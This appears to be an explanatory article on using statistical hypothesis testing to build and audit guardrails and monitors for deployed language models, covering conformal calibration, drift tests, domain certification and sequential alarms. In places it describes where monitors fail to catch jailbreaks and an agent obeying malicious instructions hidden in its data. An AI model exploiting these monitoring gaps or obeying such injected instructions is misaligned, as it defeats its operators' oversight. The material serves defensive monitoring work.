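# Statistical hypothesis testing for monitoring and guarding deployed language models

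## What does it mean to treat a guardrail as a statistical test?

Statistical hypothesis testing is a family of methods for using data to decide whether to reject a default claim, at a known risk of error. Factories use it to check whether a production line has drifted, and medical researchers use it to check whether a drug works. It also applies to deployed large language models. A company that runs such a model as a chatbot, or sells access to it through an API (an interface for sending prompts to a hosted model and receiving its outputs), has to keep checking whether something has gone wrong. Users may start sending malicious prompts, someone may retrain the model or swap in a cheaper version, or the outputs may get worse for reasons that are unclear at first. In each case, there is a default claim that data might overturn: this prompt is ordinary, this is still the same model, or these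 outputs are as good as last month's.

Much of the day-to-day protection for deployed language models comes from guardrails, which are checks outside the model that block, flag or escalate a prompt or an output. A guardrail behaves like a statistical test, though few operators think of it as one.

### Every threshold carries a false-alarm rate

Suppose a chatbot's operator filters prompts with a classifier that gives each one a score between 0 and 1, higher for prompts that look more like misuse. The operator blocks everything above 0.5. This will block some harmless prompts, because harmless people also write about poisons, passwords and weapons. If the filter blocks 300 of 10,000 harmless prompts, its false-alarm rate is 3 percent. The operator chose the 0.5 threshold, perhaps because it is halfway, but did not choose the false-alarm rate that resulted from it.

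False-alarm rates that nobody chose can be very high. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi ran five production classifiers from five vendors on paraphrases of 150 benign prompts. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected between 5 and 92 percent of the paraphrases. The prompts came from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, which collect harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so everyday traffic would set off fewer alarms. Still, an operator who installs one of these products with its default setting has no stated false-alarm rate. Punjabi concludes that the detectors are deployed as hypothesis tests but do not qualify as such statistically.

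In a statistical test, the null hypothesis is the default claim, here "this prompt is ordinary". The alternative hypothesis is what the tester suspects instead, here "this prompt is an attempt at misuse". The test itself is a rule, fixed in advance, that either rejects the null hypothesis or does not. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false alarm, or Type I error. Failing to reject a false one is a miss, or Type II error. The false-alarm rate is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, and the level of a test is the limit the tester sets on that rate beforehand. Power is the probability that the test raises an alarm when what it looks for is present. A filter that blocks 80 percent of some class of attacks has power 0.8 against that class, and may have far less against another.

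Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, gave this way of thinking its modern form. They doubted that any test based on probability could show whether one particular hypothesis was true, so they offered "rules to govern our behaviour" that keep their user from being wrong too often in the long run. A prompt filter can be treated as such a rule. If its level is 1 percent, it will stop about one harmless prompt in a hundred, or fewer, over its working life. This does not mean that a blocked prompt has a 99 percent chance of being malicious, because that chance also depends on how rare misuse is.

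Mathematics does not determine where to put the threshold. Neyman and Pearson recalled Laplace's problem of how many votes a court should require to convict, which depends on whether it is worse to punish an innocent man or to free a guilty one. They left the investigator to balance the two errors. For a chatbot, refusing to answer a nurse who asks about overdoses is like punishing the innocent man.

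### The best test, and why nobody can run it

Once the tester has fixed a false-alarm rate, there is a best possible test, provided that both hypotheses are fully specified. Write p₀(x) for the probability of prompt x when the null hypothesis is true and p₁(x) for its probability under the alternative. The Neyman-Pearson lemma states that, among all tests with a false-alarm rate of at most α, none has more power than the one that rejects the null hypothesis when

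p₁(x) / p₀(x) > c,

where the tester picks the cutoff c so that the false-alarm rate comes out at α. (If many prompts sit exactly at c, a coin toss among them uses up the allowance exactly.) The quantity on the left is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the prompt is coming from an attacker than from an ordinary user.

The reason is that blocking a kind of prompt adds false alarms in proportion to p₀ and detections in proportion to p₁, so a tester with a limit on false alarms should first block the kinds with the highest ratio p₁/p₀. The following example uses invented numbers.

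| Kind of prompt | Share of benign prompts | Share of attacks | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 93% | 30% | 0.32 |
| Role-play request | 5% | 39% | 7.8 |
| String of random characters | 1% | 30% | 30 |
| Text in a rare dialect | 1% | 1% | 1 |

With a false-positive allowance of 1 percent, the best test blocks the random strings and catches 30 percent of attacks. With 6 percent, it also blocks the role-play requests and catches 69 percent. Blocking the rare dialect instead of the random strings would use the same 1 percent but catch almost no attacks and shut out the dialect's speakers. The two kinds of prompt are equally rare among benign users, so choosing which to block requires knowledge of the attacks.

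A guardrail's operator lacks that knowledge, because attackers invent new methods and the column of attack shares may look quite different next month. A classifier trained on known attacks learns something close to the likelihood ratio for those attacks. It may be nearly the best test against them, but the lemma gives no guarantee about its performance against new methods.

The distribution of benign prompts is uncertain too. Neyman and Pearson called a hypothesis simple if it fixes the probability of every possible observation, and composite otherwise. "This prompt is ordinary" is a composite null hypothesis because it covers many acceptable distributions. Ordinary prompts differ between exam week and the summer holidays, for example, and between English and Hindi. For composite hypotheses, Neyman and Pearson proposed a modified ratio that compares the best-fitting distribution within the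 null hypothesis with the best-fitting one among all the distributions under consideration. This works when the tester can list those distributions, but no one has such a list for jailbreaks, the prompts that people write to get around a model's safety training.

Practical methods therefore use whatever score is available and guarantee only the false-alarm rate. Their power depends on how good the score is.

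### One prompt against 999 benign ones

The usual tool for limiting the false alarm rate is the p-value, a number that has probability at most a of being at or below any level a when the null hypothesis is true. A guardrail that rejects whenever p ≤ 0.01 therefore has at most a 1 percent chance of flagging a benign prompt. Computing a p-value normally requires knowing the distribution of scores for benign prompts. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that complex machine-learned detectors provide neither this distribution nor a threshold that limits false positives.

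A set of benign examples can be used in place of the distribution if the data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a well-shuffled deck are too, although they are not independent, since an ace dealt first makes a second ace less likely. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) builds a theory of prediction and testing on this assumption.

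Suppose the operator sets aside 999 benign prompts that played no part in training the filter, and scores them. This is the calibration set. A new prompt arrives, and 4 of the 999 calibration scores are at or above its score. Its conformal p-value is

p = (1 + 4) / (999 + 1) = 0.005.

If the new prompt is ordinary, it is exchangeable with the other 999, so its score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks. The chance that it ranks in the top five is 5 in 1,000. Ties can only make the p-value larger, so they can't raise the false-alarm rate. In general, with n calibration scores, p = (k + 1) / (n + 1), where k is the number of calibration scores at or above the new score.

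The argument doesn't depend on how the filter works or what benign prompts look like, so the guarantee covers every distribution in the composite null for which exchangeability holds. It would hold even for a filter that assigned random scores, though the power of such a filter would not exceed its false-alarm rate. Blocking whenever p ≤ 0.01 is the same as blocking every prompt that scores above the tenth-highest calibration score, so the operator still uses a threshold, but now with a known false-alarm rate.

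The size of the calibration set limits how low the false-alarm rate can go. A prompt that outscores all 999 benign examples gets p = 1/1,000, the lowest possible value. An operator who wants to certify a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 benign examples. With only 999 examples and a level of 0.0001, the rule would never block anything.

Near that limit the guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it holds on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. Bates and colleagues stress that an operator has only one such set, which may be unlucky. If the operator blocks only prompts that outscore all 999 calibration prompts, the average false-alarm rate is 0.001, but the true rate exceeds 0.002 whenever none of the 999 falls among the highest-scoring 0.2 percent of benign prompts. The probability of this is 0.998⁹⁹⁹, or about 13.5 percent. At a level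 of 1 percent, the true rate is more than double the target for only about one calibration set in 200. Bates and colleagues construct more cautious p-values that stay valid for any chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95 percent, though these sometimes reduce the test's power.

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. A calibration set collected in March may not represent June's users, and prompts from one long conversation are related in ways that shuffled prompts are not. A small p-value means that the filter's score for a prompt would be unusual among the calibration prompts. The prompt may be malicious, or it may come from a new kind of customer.

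### Comparing two collections

A filter that examines prompts one at a time can miss a change that is spread thinly across thousands of them. To detect such a change, the operator compares collections of prompts, such as last week's and this week's. A two-sample test checks whether two collections come from the same distribution. Its null hypothesis is P = Q, where P and Q are the distributions behind the first and second collections.

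The permutation test handles this with the same assumption as before. We first choose a statistic that should be large if the two weeks differ, such as this week's mean filter score minus last week's, and compute it on the real data. Then we pool all the prompts, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recompute the statistic, repeating this many times. If nothing has changed, the real split is just one more random split, and its statistic should look like the rest. With four prompts from each week, there are 70 ways to split the eight. If the real split gives the largest difference, p is 1/70, or about 0.014.

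For larger collections, a computer samples M random deals, counts those whose statistic is at least as large as the real one, adds one, and divides by M + 1 to get the p-value. Angelopoulos and colleagues recount that statisticians long left out the added ones and treated the result as an estimate, until Phipson and Smyth pointed out in 2010 that omitting them can push the false-alarm rate far above its nominal level. The conformal p-value also comes from a permutation test, in which the second collection holds a single prompt.

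The statistic decides which changes the test can pick up. A difference in means misses a week in which scores spread out in both directions. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two collections, responds to any difference between them, but only for single numbers. Prompts and outputs are texts. For such data many researchers use the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define as the largest difference between the average of a function under P and its average under Q, over a class of well-behaved functions. The class comes from a kernel k, a formula that measures how similar two items are, and with a kernel the definition reduces to averages over pairs:

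MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(u, u′)] + E[k(v, v′)] − 2E[k(u, v)].

Here E is the expected value, u and u′ are independent draws from P, and v and v′ are independent draws from Q. The formula adds the average similarity within each collection and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If P and Q are the same, the terms cancel. The estimate replaces each expected value with the average of k over pairs in the data, leaving out each item's similarity to itself. A permutation test then turns the estimate into a p-value.

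For example, suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question "yes" 70 percent of the time before an update and 60 percent after it. Let k be 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise. Two answers from the old model match with probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, two from the new model with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, and one answer from each model with probability 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54. So MMD² = 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.54 = 0.02.

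Exact matching works for one-word answers but fails for paragraphs, because no two paragraphs in a small sample will be identical and the estimate will have no matches to count. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes the choice of kernel as a trade-off. A kernel based solely on whether an answer passes an automatic check detects only changes in accuracy. Kernels for which MMD is zero only when P = Q, which Gretton and colleagues call characteristic, will detect any difference given enough data, but that may be more data than anyone will collect.

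No choice of kernel removes this difficulty entirely. Gretton and colleagues show that, without assumptions about how P and Q differ, no two-sample test can guarantee a given power at a fixed sample size. A rough version of their argument starts with a list of 10,000 prompts drawn from P and defines Q as the distribution that picks at random from that list. P and Q are then very different. But 100 draws from Q contain no repeats about 61 percent of the time, and in that case they are equivalent to 100 fresh draws from P, so no test can detect the difference. A longer list makes repeats even rarer. Exchangeability alone is therefore enough to guarantee a false-alarm rate, but any claim about power depends on assumptions about what the change will look like.

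Most of these ideas are older than computing. Permutation tests go back to Ronald Fisher's randomised experiments and to papers by Pitman in 1937. Abraham Wald developed sequential analysis in the 1940s, and *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) cites it as the classical source of stopping rules with controlled error rates. Modern anytime-valid tests, which extend this work using e-values, let a monitor keep testing indefinitely. The systematic use of such tests on machine-learning systems is more recent. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared ways of detecting a shift in the images reaching a classifier. The best method overall takes little computation. It runs a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each of the class probabilities that the classifier already outputs, and corrects for the number of tests. When a shift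 affected every image, this method detected it in 61 percent of trials with 50 images. When a shift affected one image in ten, the method detected it in only 66 percent of trials, even with 10,000 images. The paper left language to future work and did not offer the method as a defence against worst-case attacks, so its results are only suggestive for chatbots.

### What can change in a deployed system

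To apply any of this to a chatbot, one has to say which distribution is under test. Write x for a prompt and y for the model's output. The probability of seeing a given exchange is

p(x) p(y|x),

the probability that a user sends x, times the probability that the model answers it with y. Gao and colleagues use this form to test whether an API still serves the model it is supposed to serve. They keep the first factor the same on both sides, so that any difference must lie in the second.

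Older work on classifiers uses similar notation, but there y usually stands for the correct label, which nobody observes after deployment. For this reason, *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models* (Ginsberg, 2023) treats a change in p(x) as the only kind that an operator can detect from a deployed classifier's incoming data. A chatbot's y is its own output, so the operator can log and test it, although the log doesn't include a reliable judgment of whether the output was good.

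Such verdicts come from a checker, a guardrail that reads the exchange and gives it a score s(x, y). Three things can therefore change: the prompts, p(x); the model's responses to given prompts, p(y|x); and the score s itself. The last is easy to forget. Leong tested monitors made from reasoning models, which write out hidden working before they answer. When output was limited to 16 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned no valid score in 100 attempts. If the surrounding software treats an empty reply as a default score, the distribution of scores shifts even though the prompts and responses have not changed.

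Guardrails already produce scores, so scores are the easiest thing to monitor. But a shift in the prompts, the model or the checker can change them, so an alarm on scores alone does not identify the cause. The operator can find it by testing each part separately. Rescoring a stored set of exchanges tests the checker, because the prompts and outputs in the set are fixed. Sending the model a fixed set of prompts and comparing its outputs directly with earlier ones tests the model, p(y|x). Comparing this week's raw prompts with last week's tests p(x) without involving the model or the checker. If a new style of attack produces the same distribution of scores as ordinary traffic, no test on those scores will find it, however many prompts the operator collects.

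## How can one request or one response be tested?

A guardrail that judges a single prompt or answer has only one observation, so its standard for what counts as ordinary has to come from examples the operator collected earlier, or from a model trained on such examples.

### Recalibrating an existing classifier

The easiest approach is to keep the classifier and adjust its threshold so that the false-alarm rate has a known limit. Punjabi tried this on the five classifiers whose default thresholds had rejected 5 to 92 percent of benign paraphrases: Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4.

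The conformal p-value described earlier compares a new prompt with a shared set of benign ones. Punjabi's main method, Paraphrase-Conformal Calibration, instead sets each prompt's threshold from the classifier's scores on paraphrases of that prompt. Suppose a user asks "How do I kill a Python process?" and we generate nine paraphrases. The method assumes that a benign prompt is exchangeable with its paraphrases, so the original has a one in ten chance of scoring highest. If we reject the prompt only when it outscores all nine, the false-alarm rate is at most 10 percent, whatever classifier we use. The method also corrects for the topic. If the classifier gives high scores to every question about killing processes, the paraphrases score high too, which raises the threshold.

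Calibration cut the false-alarm rate to between 11 and 23 percent, depending on the classifier and the source of the prompts. The target was probably about 10 percent, because Punjabi describes detection rates of 10 to 14 percent as near the "structural floor", and a test with no power rejects harmful prompts at the same rate as benign ones. If the true false-alarm rate were 10 percent, a sample of 150 prompts would usually show a rate between 5 and 15 percent. Chance could therefore explain a rate of 11 percent but is unlikely to explain 23 percent.

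The exchangeability assumption is more likely to be the problem. If it held, p-values computed from these rankings would be evenly distributed for any classifier, apart from the effect of ties. Punjabi found that they were far from even, with Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances of 0.13 to 0.28. One plausible reason is that the benchmarks' creators chose the original prompts for their alarming wording. A paraphraser that replaces "kill" with "stop" produces a milder prompt, so the original ranks too high too often.

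Calibration also reduced detection. On JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests, the five classifiers caught 36 to 100 percent at their default thresholds and 10 to 42 percent after calibration. After calibration, Llama Guard 4 caught 42 percent, and the other four caught 10 to 14 percent, about the same rate at which they flagged harmless requests that sound alarming. Much of the protection that the default settings seemed to offer had come from flagging a large share of all requests.

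These results may understate how well the classifiers work. Paraphrases of a harmful request are usually harmful too, so a threshold based on them rises when it should stay low. Punjabi also offers a split-conformal version, which takes its threshold from held-out benign data and is easier to deploy. This version avoids the problem but relies on new prompts resembling the held-out ones.

### Modelling only safe use

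If a classifier lacks power against new attacks, recalibration can't supply it. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) presents T3, a system that learns what safe prompts look like, without using harmful examples, and flags prompts that look unusual. The null hypothesis is that a prompt comes from the distribution of safe prompts, and the alternative is that it comes from some other distribution.

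T3 first turns each prompt into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. It uses three embedding models and scales every embedding to length 1. It then compares a set of n incoming prompts with a set of m safe reference prompts. It draws a ball around each prompt, just large enough to reach the k-th nearest other prompt in the same set. Four features describe where an incoming prompt lies relative to these balls.

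| Feature | Definition | Expected value if all prompts are safe |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the incoming prompt lies inside any reference ball, otherwise 0 | Approaches 1 as m grows |
| Density | Number of reference balls that contain the incoming prompt, divided by km | 1/m |
| Recall | Share of reference prompts inside the incoming prompt's ball | k/n |
| Coverage | 1 if any reference prompt lies inside the incoming prompt's ball, otherwise 0 | At most 1 − (1 − k/n)ᵐ |

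The value for recall follows from a ranking argument like the one behind conformal p-values. One reference prompt and the n − 1 other incoming prompts can be ranked by their distance to a given incoming prompt. If all of these prompts come from the same distribution, the reference prompt is equally likely to have any of the n ranks, so it is among the k nearest with probability k/n. For density, the same argument shows that each reference ball contains a new safe prompt with probability k/m. On average, k of the m balls contain it, and dividing k by km gives 1/m.

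Expected values alone don't provide a threshold. T3 computes the four features with each of the three embedding models, giving twelve numbers per prompt, and models how these numbers vary among safe prompts. One version uses a Gaussian mixture, which adds up several bell-shaped distributions, and another uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the safe data. Prompts that fit the model badly get high anomaly scores. Ganguly and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the features shift when harmful prompts follow a different distribution, but they don't prove a false-alarm rate for any threshold. An operator who wants a threshold with a known false-alarm rate would still have to calibrate the score on held-out safe prompts.

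T3's reference data consisted of about 40,000 prompts from public collections of instructions for chatbots. The main measure was the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95 percent of harmful items. T3's rate was 2.0 percent on OffensEval and 3.5 percent on Davidson, two collections of offensive posts. Ganguly and colleagues contrast these figures with 75.2 and 61.7 percent for DuoGuard, which they call the best baseline. In their own results, however, the Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector, had lower rates than DuoGuard, at 51.7 and 10.7 percent. On a third collection, Civil Comments, it also did better than T3, with a rate of 14.1 percent against T3's 17.2 percent.

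A more serious problem with these tests is that the offensive items are mostly tweets and online comments, while the safe items are instructions written for chatbots. A detector could separate them by genre without detecting any harm. A fairer test would include harmless tweets and check whether T3 lets them through.

T3 does much worse when harmful prompts look more like ordinary requests. To catch 95 percent of the harmful prompts, the better of its two versions had to flag 16 percent of safe prompts on AdvBench, 45 percent on JailbreakBench, 59 percent on HarmBench and 81 percent on XSTest. Most rival detectors did even worse on the first three. On XSTest, T3's AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.68. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5.

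The premise that harmful prompts are statistically unusual holds for some kinds of harm and fails for others. Ganguly and colleagues tested detectors on pairs of chatbot replies, one that human raters had preferred and one they had rejected. The replies in a pair often differed by a phrase or a single word, and no detector did significantly better than chance. By contrast, T3 reached an AUROC of 0.98 on 46 prompts from HILL, a jailbreak that disguises harmful requests as students' questions. But the safe prompts in that test were general instructions, so the result doesn't show that T3 can tell a disguised request from a real chemistry student's question.

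Whether a prompt counts as unusual also depends on the embedding model. When the version with the one-class support vector machine used a larger embedding model, with 4 billion parameters, its false-alarm rate on OffensEval rose from 2 percent to 41 percent. It's odd that a larger model would make harmful text look less unusual, and Ganguly and colleagues don't explain it.

T3 also does not strictly test one request, because recall and coverage depend on the other incoming prompts. When Ganguly and colleagues left these two features out, the false-alarm rate at 95 percent detection rose from below 2 percent to between 21 and 35 percent. The ranking argument for recall holds wherever the incoming prompt lies, provided the other incoming prompts are safe. In live traffic, a lone harmful prompt among safe ones therefore has the same distribution of recall and coverage as a safe prompt, and only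 precision and density can distinguish it. Benchmarks supply harmful prompts in large groups that lie close together and far from the reference prompts, and T3's best results may depend on this.

### Testing the answer

When a chatbot has a narrow purpose, its answers can be easier to judge than the prompts it receives. A health-advice chatbot, for example, should not explain how to commit tax fraud, however cleverly someone asks. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* to obtain a guarantee that covers every possible prompt.

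Their method, VALID, compares two models. The deployed model L gives answer y to prompt x with probability L(y|x). A guide model G, a much smaller language model trained only on text from the intended domain, assigns the answer a probability G(y) without seeing the prompt. VALID draws an answer from L and returns it only if

log₂ [L(y|x) / G(y)] ≤ kN,

where N is the number of tokens in the answer and k is a threshold that the operator chooses. If the answer fails, VALID draws another, and after T failures it declines to respond. This is a likelihood-ratio test, with "the answer belongs to the domain" as the null hypothesis and G standing in for the distribution of in-domain answers.

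The threshold grows with N because the ratio does. In an example from Emde and colleagues, L gives every token a probability of 0.1. G gives each token of an in-domain answer 0.05 and each token of an out-of-domain answer 0.01. Each token therefore multiplies the ratio by 2 for the in-domain answer and by 10 for the out-of-domain answer. With k = 2, each token multiplies the threshold by 4, so VALID accepts the in-domain answer and rejects the out-of-domain answer at any length.

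Now write M(y|x) for the probability that the whole system returns y. Emde and colleagues prove that, for every prompt x,

M(y|x) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ · T · G(y).

This bound holds because the system can return y on a single draw only if L(y|x) is at most 2ᵏᴺG(y). The probability of returning y is therefore at most 2ᵏᴺG(y) on one draw, and at most T times that with up to T draws. In the example above, with T = 1, the probability of returning a ten-token out-of-domain answer is at most 4¹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴. A jailbreak might raise L(y|x) almost to 1, but no prompt can change G(y). The ratio of L(y|x) to G(y) would then be far too high, and VALID would reject the answer.

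VALID guarantees a limit on the probability of each unwanted answer but not on how many good answers it rejects, which is the reverse of the conformal guarantee.

The guarantee also covers only one exact text at a time. Emde and colleagues suggest that an operator who handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one out-of-domain response a year should aim for a bound of about 10⁻⁹. But the same bad advice can be worded in a huge number of ways, and if a billion wordings each have a bound of 10⁻⁹, the bounds add up to 1, which guarantees nothing. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that summing over all unwanted answers is intractable, so they report the worst bound over a finite test set.

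For medical questions, VALID paired Llama-3-8B with a 184-million-parameter guide model trained on PubMedQA, a dataset of biomedical questions and answers. To keep the bound at or below 10⁻⁵ for every answer in a test set on other topics, VALID had to reject 15 percent of good medical answers. The system's score on the PubMedQA benchmark fell from 73.4 percent without VALID to 66.7 percent at that bound and 47.7 percent at 10⁻¹⁰.

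The weak point is the guide model, which has to learn both a language and a subject from limited text. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, tested VALID on real chatbot conversations of a kind new to it. At every bound below 1, it rejected more than half of the good medical answers, so its guarantee was of little practical use. It still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of about 0.97 on the same conversations.

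Zhang and colleagues' replacement, PRISM, starts from a pretrained language model with a billion parameters. Without further training, such a model did worse than guessing at telling medical text from other text, with an AUROC below 0.3, because it assigns ordinary conversation at least as high a probability as medical text. PRISM therefore trains it on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 answers about other things. One version raises the model's probabilities for the medical answers and lowers them for the rest. Another turns the model into a classifier that gives each answer a single score.

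| Guide model | PubMedQA score at a bound of 10⁻⁵ | PubMedQA score at a bound of 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM, adjusted probabilities | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM, classifier | 72.4% | 72.4% |

Without a guide model, the score was 72.5 percent. VALID's figures are much lower here than in Emde and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the unwanted answers were more varied and the worst of them sets the threshold.

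The classifier's near-perfect result depends on how accurately it scores answers. The proof of the bound doesn't require G to be a probability distribution, so any positive score can replace it. A classifier that gives out-of-domain answers extremely low scores will therefore produce extremely small bounds. But if it misclassifies a piece of bad advice as good medicine, the bound for that advice is useless, even though it still holds against every prompt.

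Some bad answers are hard to recognise. Zhang and colleagues reversed the correct answers in PubMedQA and had a language model write convincing explanations for the false ones. PRISM's classifier reached an AUROC of 0.92 on this misinformation, compared with 0.80 for the better of two VALID guides. Like VALID, PRISM does not take the prompt into account. Emde and colleagues point out that "Once a year" is a fine answer to a question about tax returns but a terrible one to a question about how often to shower. They suggest training the deployed model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer.

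### Comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate

Any detector can catch more harmful prompts by flagging more prompts of every kind, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. AUROC accounts for both rates by averaging over all thresholds, but an operator has to pick one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a monitor that read an AI agent's internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text, to predict whether the agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in its data. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold set for a 5 percent false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed.

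Calibration doesn't guarantee that two detectors have the same false-alarm rate. In Gao's experiment, thresholds meant to give a rate of 10 percent gave 18.7 to 20.0 percent on the test data. Small samples make the problem worse. To certify a rate of at most 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, an operator needs at least 59 independent benign cases, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05. One of Gao's benchmarks had only 23, too few to certify even 10 percent, so the procedure set no threshold.

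*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) shows how much a matched comparison can change the results. It studies monitors that check a model's activations for signs of harm and are meant to catch requests the model would wrongly answer. One such monitor, Latent Guard, compares a prompt's activations with the average activations for harmful prompts and for harmless ones.

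At its published threshold, Latent Guard did little better than chance on jailbreak-style prompts. The share of harmful prompts it missed plus the share of harmless prompts it flagged was between 0.78 and 0.96, compared with 1 for random guessing. Which error was more common varied by model. The main difference between models was how readily Latent Guard flagged any prompt, harmful or not, so detection rates alone would wrongly suggest that it worked well on some models and badly on others.

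Mishra and colleagues compared detectors with each model's own refusals. They tested 15 models on 2,248 reworded prompts, some harmful and some harmless. The typical model refused 4.5 percent of the harmless prompts and 32 percent of the harmful ones. For each model, they set every detector's threshold so that it flagged the same number of harmless prompts as the model had refused.

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught (median over models) |
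|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard, read at the end of the user's prompt | 23% |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 24% |
| Classifier based on sentence embeddings | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, read just before the reply | 44% |

Latent Guard caught the most when it read the model's activations just before the reply. But by then the activations largely reflect the model's decision about whether to refuse, so the monitor misses most of what the model misses. When it read them at the end of the prompt, it caught less than the refusals it was supposed to supplement, and about as much as a classifier that only counts words. Part of Latent Guard's advantage also comes from how Mishra and colleagues counted refusals, by searching for stock phrases. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this search had counted as answers, only 13 gave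 harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words.

The comparison relies on an imprecise threshold for each model, because only about 24 flagged harmless prompts determine it. The result also depends on which harmless prompts are used. When Mishra and colleagues set the thresholds using only harmless requests that sounded violent or criminal, a simple classifier trained on activations at the end of the prompt caught 47 percentage points more harmful prompts than the models' refusals did. At those thresholds, however, the classifier also flagged 59 percent of harmless requests in jailbreak-style wording, while the models refused only 4 percent of them.

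## How can a monitor keep testing without piling up false alarms?

A monitor repeatedly tests a stream of traffic for changes, and each test can raise a false alarm. Suppose an operator runs a test every day at the 5 percent significance level, using only that day's data. If nothing ever changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 percent. Over a year, a false alarm is practically certain.

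The operator could make the tests stricter over time. If the test on day t has a level of 0.05/(t(t + 1)), the levels never add up to more than 0.05, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 percent. But by day 30 the level has fallen to about 0.00005, and each test uses only that day's data. A small but persistent change could go unnoticed for years, so a better monitor would accumulate evidence across days.

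### Betting against the null hypothesis

A monitor can use anytime-valid tests, which keep the false-alarm rate within a set limit no matter how often the operator looks at the results or when the operator stops. These tests use e-values, which are non-negative numbers whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true.

*Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (Clerico, Wegel and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test as a betting game. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each observation, chooses a bet against the null hypothesis. The observation then determines an e-value, which multiplies the gambler's wealth. If the null hypothesis is true, no bet makes money on average, so a large wealth is evidence that it is false. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2023) calls the wealth a test martingale when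 the game is exactly fair. An e-process is more general. Under the null hypothesis, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the test stops, even if no single series of bets produces it.

By Ville's inequality (1939), if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/a is at most a. A monitor that raises an alarm only when wealth reaches 1/a therefore has at most probability a of ever raising a false alarm. Suppose many gamblers each start with 1 and quit if they reach 20. Because the game is at best fair, their average final wealth can't exceed 1. If more than one in twenty reached 20, those gamblers alone would push the average above 1.

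For example, suppose a guardrail normally flags 2 percent of requests, and the operator wants to know if the rate doubles to 4 percent. Each flagged request multiplies wealth by 0.04/0.02 = 2, and each unflagged one by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. At the normal rate the average multiplier is

0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1,

so the game is fair. The multipliers are the likelihood ratios of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, now multiplied together request by request. If the rate really is 4 percent, the logarithm of wealth grows on average by

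0.04 ln 2 + 0.96 ln(0.96/0.98) ≈ 0.0079

per request. An operator who allows a 5 percent chance of a false alarm needs a wealth of 20, and ln 20 is about 3.0, so the alarm comes after roughly 380 requests, about 15 of them flagged. Individual runs vary widely around that figure.

The speed depends on guessing the size of the change. If the rate rises only to 3 percent, the same bets take about 3,800 requests to reach 20, while bets designed for 3 percent would take about 1,350. Below about 2.9 percent, wealth tends to shrink and the alarm may never come. An operator who is unsure can divide the initial wealth among several kinds of bet, because an average of valid wealth processes is also valid. (The same averaging can merge e-values from different monitors, and similar bets can test whether a model's behaviour has become more harmful.)

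The example assumes that the operator knows the normal rate. When the normal distribution of scores is unknown, the monitor can bet on conformal p-values instead. One such bet multiplies wealth by 1/(2√p), which has an expected value of 1 if p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies wealth by 5, 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and 1 halves it.

However, each p-value has to be valid whatever the earlier ones were. Ranking every new prompt against one fixed calibration set doesn't ensure this, because an unlucky set can make all the later p-values slightly too small, and the wealth process compounds the error. The classical solution is to rank each new score among all the scores so far, breaking ties at random. If the stream is exchangeable, these p-values are independent. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes an open-source package, nonconform,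 that turns p-values into wealth in this way. If the p-values are valid, a threshold of 100 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm on a stream to at most 1 percent.

### Changes that come late

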